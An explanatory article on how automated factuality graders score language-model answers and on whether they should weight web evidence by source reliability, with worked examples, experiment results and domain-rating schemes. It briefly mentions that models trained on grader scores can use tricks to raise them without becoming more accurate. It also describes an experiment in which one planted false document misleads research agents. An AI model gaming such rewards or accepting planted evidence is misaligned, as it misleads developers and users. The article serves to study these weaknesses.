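# Weighting evidence by source reliability in automated fact-checking

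## How a factuality grader reaches a verdict, and what it assumes about its sources

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge claims against evidence. Journalists have long done this by hand, and a single claim can take them hours or days. Researchers in language processing have been turning the task into a sequence of programs for the past decade or so, and much of their work now focuses on the long answers that large language models write. A factuality grader is a program that splits such an answer into claims, finds evidence for each one and scores the answer by how many claims the evidence supports. Developers use graders to compare models, and some use the scores to train them.

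Most graders treat evidence alike, whether it comes from an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a company's own site or a travel blog. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, found that most systems assume a trusted source, such as Wikipedia or search engine results, and define truth as agreement with that source. If the source is wrong, the verdict will be wrong too. Source weighting is meant to reduce such errors by giving more weight to evidence from reliable sources or leaving out unreliable ones. How much this can help depends on where trust in a source enters the grading process.

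### From an answer to a score

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about a bridge (the bridge, river and designer are fictional): "Harrow Bridge crosses the River Ollen and opened to traffic in 1931. Edith Marsh designed it. It stands over the water like a resting heron, and it closed for repairs in 1968."

The grader first uses a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, short statements that a reader can judge true or false one at a time. Each claim must replace pronouns with what they refer to, because nobody can check "it closed for repairs in 1968" without knowing what closed. Some graders extract every statement, including the heron simile, which no web page will ever support, so the score drops needlessly. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) presents a grader designed to avoid this. It extracts only claims about events and states that evidence could settle, which leaves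 four claims in this answer.

VeriScore then submits each claim, unchanged, to Google Search and keeps the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. The judging model, usually another language model, therefore works from a few lines of each page. It also receives the link, but no step of the calculation uses it. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and none contradicts any part. All other claims, whether contradicted or unresolved, count as unsupported.

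| Atomic claim | The facts | What the search returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow Bridge crosses the River Ollen. | True | A map and an encyclopedia entry | Supported |
| Harrow Bridge opened to traffic in 1931. | False: work began in 1931, and the bridge opened in 1934 | Three travel sites with the date 1931 | Supported |
| Edith Marsh designed Harrow Bridge. | True | An engineering society's page | Supported |
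| Harrow Bridge closed for repairs in 1968. | True | Nothing useful: the only record is an old newspaper missing from the search index | Unsupported |

The simplest score is factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. With S supported claims out of T claims in all:

P = S / T

Here P is 3/4, or 0.75. Precision alone rewards caution, since an answer consisting only of "Harrow Bridge crosses the River Ollen" would score a perfect 1. F1@K corrects for this by adding a recall term, where K is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain:

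R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

If K is 5, the bridge answer has a recall of 0.6 and an F1@5 of 0.67, while the one-claim answer's F1@5 falls to 0.33. Lowering K to 3 raises the score for the bridge answer's four claims to 0.86. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims produced by the models being compared, so a model's score depends partly on the other models in the comparison. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) defines recall differently, counting all claims, supported or not. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

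### The graders, old and new

Two systems from before 2025 set the pattern for later graders. One is *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which had models write biographies and checked each atomic claim against Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the share of its claims that the source supports, averaged over the prompts it doesn't refuse. When people labelled the claims, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the search-assisted PerplexityAI scored 71.5%. The paper states three assumptions behind the score: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions hold reasonably well there, and they warned against using the score with sources that often conflict.

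SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator from Google DeepMind, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, drops claims irrelevant to the question, and by default runs five rounds of query and search before reaching a verdict. Switching to Google Search greatly widened coverage, but it gave up the single curated source that had made it plausible to assume the evidence would not conflict.

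Current graders mostly keep this structure. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, running on GPT-5, as its main measure, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses VeriScore to compare five training methods. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version. For long research reports, developers have moved to agents that search repeatedly and read more than snippets. The agent in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) labels statements Right, Wrong or Unknown, and *MiroEval* (2026) extends the approach to evidence in files supplied with the task. In DeepResearchEval, the judging model is prompted to use reliable sources "whenever possible", but the calculation does not weight evidence by reliability.

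The agents can be much better at finding and reading evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested graders on 621 claims from research reports, using GPT-4.1 for every grader. SAFE reached 55.9% accuracy and VeriScore 52.5%. Their own agent, which summarises whole documents and then asks follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4%. None of the stages they describe assigns a weight to a source.

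### What agreement with human annotators measures

SAFE became known for a comparison with human annotators. According to The Decoder, its ratings matched human labels from an earlier dataset for 72% of 16,011 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76 and the annotators right in 19. If those 100 cases are typical, the human labels were wrong on about a fifth of all the facts. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the annotators.

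The researchers called this superhuman performance. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI hype, objected in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* that it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The annotators, freelancers paid $15 to $25 an hour, had checked claims in the FActScore biographies against English Wikipedia, while SAFE used Google. A careful annotator would label a true fact missing from Wikipedia "not supported", while SAFE would label it "supported". Some of the disagreement therefore reflects a difference in evidence rather than skill.

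Giving the annotators and the grader the same evidence removes that problem but creates a worse one. Song and colleagues gave three annotators 320 claims and the search results that VeriScore had retrieved for them, and asked whether the results supported each claim. On the 50 claims that all three labelled, the annotators agreed unanimously 82% of the time. Song and colleagues then used the human labels to choose the best judging model. This is a sound test of whether a model reads the evidence correctly, but it cannot show that the pages were true. If three travel sites give 1931 as the year Harrow Bridge opened, an annotator and the grader will both mark that date as supported, and their agreement will count as a success even if the date is wrong.

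In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) let annotators use the whole internet to check 786 biographical facts. FActScore matched the annotators' majority verdict on 70.0% of facts, SAFE on 84.5%, and BAFE, the paper's own grader, on 89.3%. BAFE tries Wikipedia first and uses Google only when Wikipedia fails. Letting annotators look past the snippets helps somewhat, but they still searched the same web as the graders, so a widely copied error can reach both.

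Using claims with known answers reduces this dependence. For DeepFact, Huang and colleagues planted errors in sentences from real research reports. They hid these sentences, along with some verified ones, among the claims that PhD-level specialists were checking in their own fields. Working alone, the specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims. This suggests that human agreement is a weak standard for difficult material, even setting aside where the evidence came from.

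### Relevance, support and correctness

Such tests do not check whether the sources are correct, as the example of the bridge's opening date shows. The three travel pages are *relevant*, because they concern Harrow Bridge and when it opened. They *support* the claim, because anyone who trusted them would conclude that the bridge opened in 1931. But they are not *correct*, so the verdict is false even though the search found pages on the right subject and the judging model read them accurately.

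Relevance, support and correctness each need a separate check, but the standard pipeline checks only the first two. The search engine handles relevance. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) point out in *Show Me the Work* that search engines are optimised for relevance, not for judging truth. The judging model handles support. A stronger model may also happen to remember the right date or recognise a doubtful site, but the procedure doesn't require it to.

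Wikipedia can also be wrong. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported and found one where Wikipedia contradicted itself. A sentence said the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala had won various debut-director awards for the film *Kick*, but a table listed only one. The table was accurate, and the news article cited for the sentence did not support it. A grader that retrieved only the sentence would have marked the claim as supported.

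In the VeriScore study, annotators found both supporting and contradicting search results for only 7 of the 320 claims, so disagreement between pages would seldom help a grader identify unreliable ones. Either the pages were mostly right or their errors went uncontradicted in the top ten results, and the count doesn't show which.

Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" when a system does not assess the evidence itself, and Huang and Chen note that their score means support by Wikipedia, not truth in general. The grader in *CompareDR* (2026) records separately whether a report's cited source supports a claim and whether the available evidence as a whole does. This catches misleading citations, but the factual verdict still depends on which pages are available.

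### False support and false rejection

A grader can make two kinds of error. It can mark a false claim as supported (false support), as with the 1931 opening, or mark a true claim as unsupported or false (false rejection), as with the 1968 closure. In the bridge example, the two errors cancel out in the score. Three of the four claims are true, so the precision of 0.75 is correct even though half the verdicts are wrong.

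Similarly, in the FActScore experiments, ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller model, but it mostly erred by marking unsupported claims as supported, which inflated its overall score. The smaller model made more mistakes, in both directions, yet its score was often closer to the human one, so an accurate overall score is poor evidence that the individual verdicts are accurate.

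Whether a grader mostly rejects supported claims or accepts unsupported ones depends on its design. SAFE recognised only 40.6% of the claims that the DeepFact benchmark counts as supported, because graders that depend on snippets tend to return "unsupported" when a search fails. GPT-Researcher, a research agent adapted for grading, recognised 98.9%, but a third of the claims it accepted were unsupported. It treated passages on roughly the right topic as proof. Amatya and colleagues found a milder form of SAFE's pattern in VeriScore. Where their two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

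Source weighting can remove false support caused by a bad page, but not false support caused by the judging model misreading a good one. It can also make a grader reject true claims, because a source it discounts may be the only one that records them. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against only the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about twenty points for every method that wrote long answers. To tell how many of the claims that lost support were false, we would also need to know the reliability gap, which is a grader's accuracy on vetted evidence minus its accuracy on the evidence it retrieves.

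These errors do more harm when the score is used as a training reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast version of VeriScore, with live Google Search, in the training loop of a language model. Such training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. An answer with the date 1931 would earn credit, while the correct date, 1934, would lose credit because three pages contradict it. The 1968 closure would lose credit too. Errors that cancelled out in the average now all push the model towards whatever is easy to find online. Separately, models can use tricks to raise such scores without becoming more accurate.

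### Four ways to discount a weak source

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) acknowledge in *SAGE* that their search-based grader cannot discount several sources that agree on a wrong claim, and they suggest credibility scoring as an extension. There are four main ways for a grader to account for source reliability. It can weight each evidence item by a domain rating, a published score for a website's general reliability. It can accept evidence only from an allowlist, a list of approved sources. Where no rating exists, it can estimate a credibility score from data, such as how often a site agrees with others or what its pages and links look like. Or it can require agreement among independent sources, meaning sources that gathered their information separately, so that three travel sites repeating one old brochure would count as one source for the opening of Harrow Bridge.

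## Measuring how many errors come from unreliable evidence

Before adopting any of these methods, a developer needs to know how much accuracy the grader loses to bad pages. If the loss is only one or two points, a system of source ratings is hardly worth building. The developer can measure the loss by running the grader twice on claims already known to be true or false, such as the planted errors in DeepFact. The first run uses whatever evidence the grader retrieves, and the second uses passages that someone has checked and found both correct and sufficient to settle the claim. The judging model and its prompt stay the same in both runs.

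### The reliability gap

The second run's accuracy minus the first's is the reliability gap. A weighting method works with the retrieved evidence and tries to bring accuracy up towards the vetted figure. Its success is the share of the gap closed:

share closed = (accuracy with weighting − accuracy on retrieved evidence) / reliability gap

Suppose a grader judges 200 claims. It gets 160 right on retrieved evidence (80%) and 176 right on vetted evidence (88%), so the reliability gap is 8 percentage points. If a version that weights its sources by reliability gets 168 right (84%), it has closed half the gap.

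The other 12 points are the 24 claims that the grader gets wrong even on vetted evidence. The pages are correct there, so the fault must lie elsewhere. Perhaps the grader split the claim badly, the judging model misread a good page, or the person who vetted the evidence overlooked something. Weighting cannot win these points, because even perfect weights only put good pages in front of the same judging model. (A search does sometimes find a good page that the vetted set lacks, so 88% is a practical ceiling rather than a strict one.)

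If weighting raises a grader's correct verdicts from 160 to 168, the net gain of 8 may come from correcting 9 wrong verdicts and making 1 right verdict wrong, or from correcting 14 and making 6 wrong. An exact McNemar test gives the probability that fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven. The probability is about 0.02 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so only the first is good evidence of an improvement.

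Some of the change may also be noise. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran the same checker twice on 293 claims with the model's randomness turned off. The judging model received identical requests for 292 of the claims, yet 32 verdicts changed, and accuracy on the three sets of claims moved by 4, 5 and 2 points. The weighted grader's 4-point gain is within that range, so each condition needs several runs.

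### Why the gap overstates the harm from bad sources

Vetted evidence is more reliable than retrieved evidence, but it is also more complete and free of the irrelevant pages that a search returns. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replaced retrieved passages with ones that annotators had chosen, and the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 points across four datasets. Much of that gain had little to do with source reliability. On ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, the models were 19 and 24 points less accurate with retrieved evidence than with none, although the collection they searched consisted entirely of scientific abstracts. The search seldom found the right abstracts, a problem that rating domains would not have fixed.

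Pavlíček and colleagues provide a clearer case. They checked claims first against small collections that held only annotated evidence, then against full collections. Accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER and from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0, both sets of claims based on Wikipedia. It fell from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. Every passage used for the two FEVER sets came from Wikipedia, so the drops of 19 and 17 points occurred without any change of source. Nearly all of the lost accuracy on these sets was on claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". When the checker searched all of Wikipedia, it found passages on the subject and gave a firm verdict anyway. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those verdicts were justified.

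The gap is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on what source weighting can gain. A third run, using both the retrieved pages and the vetted passages, helps narrow this limit. If the grader in the example now gets 166 claims right, about 6 of the 16 claims in the gap lacked evidence. The other 10 stay wrong even with the right passage included, so something among the retrieved pages is misleading or distracting the grader. This division is approximate because a grader can correctly reject a false claim by discarding the bad page that supports it, even without a good page.

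Vetted evidence can also inflate the gap by revealing the answer. Fact-checking articles are an obvious source of such evidence, but they state their verdicts, so a grader can score well on the vetted run by copying them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) describes a remedy in which a language model removes any sentence that names a verdict, quotes the fact-checker's conclusion or strongly implies that the claim is true or false, and keeps the rest word for word.

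### Sorting the errors by cause

The runs give only totals, so an auditor has to read the individual errors to learn why they happened. For each error, the auditor compares the atomic claim with the original answer, then reads the passages exactly as the judging model received them and asks what verdict those passages would justify if they were true.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Example from the bridge answer | Can source weighting help? |
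|---|---|---|---|
| Bad claim splitting | The atomic claim changes the answer's meaning or makes no sense alone | "It closed for repairs in 1968", with no mention of the bridge | No |
| Missing evidence | The passages do not settle the claim | The 1968 closure, which appears only in an unindexed newspaper | No |
| Wrong inference | The passages justify a different verdict from the grader's | The engineering society's page names Edith Marsh, but the grader answers "unsupported" | No |
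| Wrong source | The passages justify the grader's verdict, but they are false | The three travel sites that give 1931 as the opening date | Yes |

An error can have two causes, as when a search misses a good page and returns a bad one. An auditor who stops at the first fault will record only the missing evidence. The audit by Pavlíček and colleagues has this weakness because it has no category for false pages. Of 90 errors on claims with annotated evidence in the full collections, 68 occurred where some of that evidence was absent from the collection, missed by the search or dropped before judging. Another 20 occurred with the evidence available for judging, and 2 were technical failures. False pages may have contributed to some of the 68.

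Search snippets with too little information cause errors that are easy to mistake for errors caused by unreliable sources. Zhao and colleagues describe two such errors by SAFE. One claim stated that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia page covers his stage career, but SAFE retrieved only fragments with his birth date and screen credits, some followed by Google's notice that the words "career" and "plays" were missing. It marked the claim unsupported. The other claim correctly stated that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning one line from an awards page, "75 wins & 50 nominations. Academy Awards, USA", which SAFE interpreted as 50 Academy Award nominations.

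An auditor who saw only that line might blame the site, and a rating system that learned from such cases would lower the rating of an accurate page. BAFE retrieved the same line along with a Wikipedia sentence about the four nominations, and reached the correct verdict. An auditor can usually tell whether the source or the excerpt is at fault by opening the full page.

An inference error can also look like a source problem. In four cases that Pavlíček and colleagues examined, the search found sound evidence tracing a false claim to a satirical or fabricated news site. The judging model treated this as no indication of whether the event had happened and returned no verdict.

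Of the causes of error that researchers have counted, claim splitting seems to do the least damage. *VetScore* (2026), on grading answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 text segments after splitting (9%), and correcting them changed the scores by only 0.006 on average. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 410 claims found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that could not stand alone. Over-strict judging is a bigger problem, at least in *Peerify* (2026), which tests how well models check statements from peer reviews. In 83 of 150 errors there, the model found the right passage but required some small detail to be repeated word for word. In another 54, the search missed the passage.

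None of these audits counts wrong sources. That is reasonable for some tasks, such as checking statements about a paper, where the grader can treat the paper as the authority, but less so on the open web. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) warns that web evidence may be out of date, yet its error analysis covers only claim splitting, insufficient evidence, ambiguous labels and faulty reasoning. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the citations of 14 models had working links, relevant pages and passages that supported the claims. Support ranged from 39% to 77% among the leading commercial models, but a working link to a relevant page that supported the claim would have passed all three tests even if the page was false.

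*The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) lists unreliable evidence as one of five things that make a claim hard to check, separate from poor search ranking and difficult inference. Its example is a claim about premeditation in the Oscar Pistorius murder case, for which the best search results were a news-show transcript and a reader's comment. The paper doesn't count such cases, and counts for current graders are hard to find. The available evidence comes from experiments that plant a false page and from surveys of the pages that search engines return.

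### What one false document can do

*DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on 100 questions with a closed collection of documents. For each question, the researchers wrote two sets of ordinary business records. Either set is enough to work out the answer, but no single record states it. One question asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records to identify Brindle Components.

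In the second condition, the researchers added one document that stated a wrong answer outright. For the supplier question, it was a short trade-publication review naming Orison Fabrication. All the true records stayed in the collection, so this comparison avoids the main flaw of the reliability gap, which is that it mixes missing evidence with misleading evidence.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Share of correct answers that switched to the planted one |
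|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four models that could do the task lost between 66 and 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it had few correct answers to begin with. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a different framework, MiroFlow, so the result does not depend on one agent design.

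In a single run that the researchers analysed in detail, GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record for every question, with or without the false document, so its errors did not come simply from failing to find the truth. With the false document present, it searched 4.5 times per question instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45. It switched from the right answer to the planted one on 68 questions, and it had retrieved a complete set for only 10 of those.

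*DRNOISE* expresses the two ways of failing in a formula. Let r be the probability that the agent finds records refuting the false answer before it stops searching. The probability d that it gives the false answer is then

d = (1 − r)a + rb

where a is the probability of giving the false answer without having found a refutation, and b the probability of giving it after finding one. Even an agent that always heeds a refutation (b = 0) can fail often if it stops early. Suppose a refutation takes m further searches, the agent has a probability s of stopping before each, and it accepts the false answer whenever it stops. It then gives the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m. With s = 0.2 and m = 3, that is 49%. Weights that act only after the search has ended come too late for such an agent, because it never retrieved the records that would have corrected it.

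The false document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 69 points when the model had to search for evidence itself, but by only 9 points when it was given all the records at once. In the latter setup, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false document and 91 with it.

The most informative test for source weighting presented the false claim in different kinds of document. GPT-5.4 answered 81 questions correctly without the false document. When the document was added, the model accepted the false claim on 84.0% of those questions if it came from a trade publication, 82.7% if it came from an official audit report and 54.3% if it came from an anonymous forum post. The model therefore discounts a weak-looking source even without ratings, but far too little. This may overstate how well it judges sources, because the forum post also used hedged wording, which the model may have responded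 to. Weighting documents by how official they look would have made matters worse, because the audit report was just as false as the forum post.

A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy with the false document from 12% to 28%. Two prompts that told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records raised its accuracy to 67% and 64%, but those prompts described the trap the researchers had set.

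These agents were answering questions rather than grading claims, and every question came with a false document. The experiment therefore measures how much harm a bad page does once it is present, but the total harm also depends on how often such pages turn up. If a grader retrieves such a page for one claim in twenty and follows it four times in five, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, assuming it would otherwise have judged those claims correctly.

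### The quality of the pages that AI search returns

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) compared the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, with the sites in the ordinary results. They ran the same queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million results. They looked up each site in Media Bias/Fact Check, a database of ratings for more than 9,200 media sources. AI Overviews cited significantly more low-credibility sites than ordinary search did, and fewer high-credibility ones.

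That finding is based on a small part of the evidence, because the database had ratings for only 18.7% of the sites in AI Overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results. Aral and colleagues also grouped medium-credibility sites with low-credibility ones, so a site with a mixed record of accuracy counted the same as one promoting conspiracy theories.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found the opposite. They ran 55,393 trending queries from the United States in March and April 2026, and the sites that AI Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of results. Their continuous credibility score could separate sites that broad categories lump together. But their queries and dates also differed, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. They also split the summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed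 to support 11% of them. This rate varied little with the source's credibility, which suggests that better sources would not prevent most of these errors.

Ratings of whole sites are a crude guide to the pages on them. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had experts inspect the sources directly. The system they tested, an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, was instructed to prefer reputable sources, but experts still flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web-search answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency did not indicate the quality of its sources. A grader that searches the web on similar topics will probably also retrieve poor sources often, but a flag does not show that the page was wrong on the point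 in question, since an untrustworthy site may still give the right date for a treaty.

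## Weighting evidence by published ratings of websites

The quickest way to build source reliability into a grader is to use existing domain ratings. Several organisations publish them for thousands of sites, and misinformation researchers have relied on them for years. But the ratings are mostly meant to describe how responsibly an outlet behaves, while a grader has to assess whether a particular page is right about a particular claim.

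### How the ratings are made

NewsGuard is a company whose journalists rate news and information sites from 0 to 100. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, each worth a fixed number of points. A site gets all of a criterion's points if it passes and none if it fails.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or seriously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
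| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

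A NewsGuard analyst drafts the rating and asks the site for comment if it seems likely to fail any of the criteria. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives then review the rating. NewsGuard describes sites that score below 60 as unreliable.

The two criteria that bear most directly on accuracy are together worth 40 points. A site that failed both but passed everything else would score 60, just enough to be rated acceptable. A site that passed both could still score only 57.5 if it published no corrections, mixed news with opinion and did not disclose its owner, editors or authors. A reader might reasonably be wary of the second site, but a grader checking a date might do better to trust it.

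Media Bias/Fact Check, whose database Aral and colleagues used to rate the sites in search results, scores factual reporting from 0 to 10. Low scores are good, so a developer has to reverse the scale. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the formula as a weighted average:

score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

Each part also runs from 0 to 10. In the organisation's own example, a site with 4 for failed fact checks, 6 for sourcing, 7 for transparency and 6 for one-sidedness scores 5.45, which counts as "Mixed". For the first part, a site gets a point, up to ten, for each failed fact check or documented case of misinformation from the past five years that it has not corrected. Because this is a count rather than a rate, a large newspaper has many more chances to gain points than a small site that fact-checkers never look at.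 By the formula alone, a site with ten failed checks and a perfect record otherwise scores 4.0, or "Mostly Factual", while one with no failed checks but 9 for both sourcing and transparency scores 4.5, or "Mixed".

Media Bias/Fact Check also publishes a credibility rating, which is less suitable for a grader. It awards up to 4 points for factual reporting, 3 for lack of political bias, 2 for traffic and 1 for being at least ten years old, and deducts 1 or 2 where the press is not free. The *Bangkok Post* gets only 1 point for factual reporting but still scores 5 overall, the top of the medium band. Without the deduction for limited press freedom in Thailand, it would score 6 and count as highly credible.

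### Combining the ratings, and how far they agree

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, combined six sets of ratings into one score for each of 11,520 domains. Besides NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, they used Ad Fontes Media, whose analysts rate individual articles; a panel of eight professional fact-checkers; a collection of older lists of problematic sites; and the Iffy index of unreliable sites. Every set had gaps, so they used a statistical model to predict the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the sets that captures the most variation among the sites. That combination accounted for 68% of the variation. On a scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scores 1.00, *The New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News 0.00.

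The composite is free to download, but the public version leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because NewsGuard does not allow others to publish aggregates that include them. The other five sets together list at most 9,714 domains, so the public score for at least 1,806 of the composite's 11,520 domains depends almost entirely on predicted values. The ratings also date from 2022, so the composite omits newer sites and does not reflect later changes at the outlets it covers.

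Before missing values were predicted, the correlations between pairs of sets of ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues argue that such agreement between raters with different criteria suggests real differences in journalistic standards. That inference is fair for the extremes, since every rater places Reuters above Natural News, but such easy cases raise the correlation. Agreement on individual sites can be much worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, Media Bias/Fact Check gave the left-leaning site Common Dreams 0.75, while the fact-checkers gave it 0.03.

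Raters who agree can also all be wrong, especially when they draw on the same judgments. The Iffy index lists sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates as having low credibility. Media Bias/Fact Check relies mainly on members of the International Fact-Checking Network, which also supplied the panel of fact-checkers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all six sets of ratings would carry over into the composite. Testing accuracy itself would require sampling statements from sites at each score and checking how many were true.

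Some projects use one set of ratings and fill its gaps from another. The Center for Social Media Responsibility's *Iffy Quotient Whitepaper v2* describes using NewsGuard first and Media Bias/Fact Check only for sites that NewsGuard has not rated. This widens coverage, but a score of 0.6 does not mean the same thing in every set. In the data that Lin and colleagues collected, 80% of the sites rated by fact-checkers fell below 0.60, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media. Part of the difference arises because the two groups rated different sites. A developer who mixes two sets should first convert one scale to the other, using the sites that appear in both.

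### From a page to a weight

The grader first has to work out who published the page. It follows redirects and shortened links to the final address, then reduces that address to a domain. It can do this with the Public Suffix List, a catalogue of endings under which people can register names. Simply keeping the last two parts of the name would turn "news.example.co.uk" into "co.uk". The list also covers many hosting services, so the grader can treat two blogs on the same service as separate sites.

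Subdomains of the same website can differ in reliability. A newspaper may host its archive and its readers' blogs under one domain, and a university may host both a research institute and students' home pages. A sensible procedure is to look for a rating of the exact subdomain first and use the parent domain's rating only if the same editors are responsible for both.

Content hosted on large platforms is harder to rate. NewsGuard gives no score to sites that mainly carry unvetted posts by users, and Lin and colleagues excluded YouTube, Medium, WordPress, Yahoo and MSN, among others, from their analysis. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes social and video platforms. A grader that did the same would discard a government agency's videos along with the rumours, so it is better to identify the account that posted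 the content. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that evaluates a link to the BBC's account on X as BBCNews, not as x.com. The grader can then apply the BBC's rating, provided it has a checked list of which accounts belong to which publishers. Similarly, a syndicated Associated Press report should carry the agency's rating even when the grader finds it on a poorly rated site, unless the site has altered the text.

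The simplest way to turn a rating into a weight is to use a cut-off. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* classes a site as unreliable if it scores below 60 with NewsGuard and, in a separate check, if it scores 7 or higher with Media Bias/Fact Check. A grader with a cut-off at 60 would give full weight to the site that failed both accuracy criteria and none to the more accurate site at 57.5. Its weights would also be unstable. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, which covers ratings from 2019 to 2024, warns that large outlets such as *Breitbart* and Germany's *Bild* score close to the cut-off, so a small change in score can reclassify a great deal of material. It recommends using the full range of scores and recording the date of the data. NewsGuard itself has stopped showing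 readers a red or green mark based on the cut-off and now shows the score, according to its *Note to Users*.

Dividing the score by 100 avoids the sudden jump, but a site with 90 points isn't necessarily right 90% of the time. To find out how accuracy varies with score, a developer can take claims with known answers, group the retrieved pages by their sites' scores and count how often each group is right. If pages from sites scoring 40 to 59 are right 85% of the time and those from sites scoring 75 or more are right 88% of the time, the ratings barely help on that kind of claim, and the weights should be nearly equal.

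### How many pages have a rating

Most pages that a search returns have no rating. Media Bias/Fact Check had ratings for only about a fifth of the sites in the Google results that Aral and colleagues collected, and most of the rest were not obscure. In AI Overviews, 76.7% of the cited sites appeared on a list of the million most requested domains, so more than half of the cited sites were on the list but unrated. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) mention what is probably the main reason in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*: Media Bias/Fact Check covers only news sites, and people search for much besides news.

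NewsGuard did somewhat better in *The Role of Search Engines* (Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues, 2025), a study of searches about LGBTIQ+ issues in the United Kingdom, Germany and France. It had data on 36% to 40% of the results in each country, but on only 10% to 12% of the distinct sites. Its share of results was higher because popular sites are more likely to have a rating and also appear repeatedly. Coverage also varied by search engine, from 21% of Mojeek's results to 35% of Google's and 51% of Bing's. NewsGuard advertises that it covers the news sites responsible for 95% of online engagement, which is compatible with these lower figures because they include everything a search returns, not just news.

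If a fifth of results have a rating, a grader that retrieves ten pages will find two rated ones on average. If ratings were spread at random, about 11% of claims would have no rated page (0.8 to the power of 10). In practice, ratings cluster around news, so a claim about an old bridge is much more likely to have none.

Even rated pages may be hard to tell apart. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* lists 5,228 of its 9,850 live sources as "High" for factual reporting, so a grader that used only the named levels would give more than half of them the same weight. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), GPT models with web search already tended to cite sites with high NewsGuard scores, so weighting would change little for political claims.

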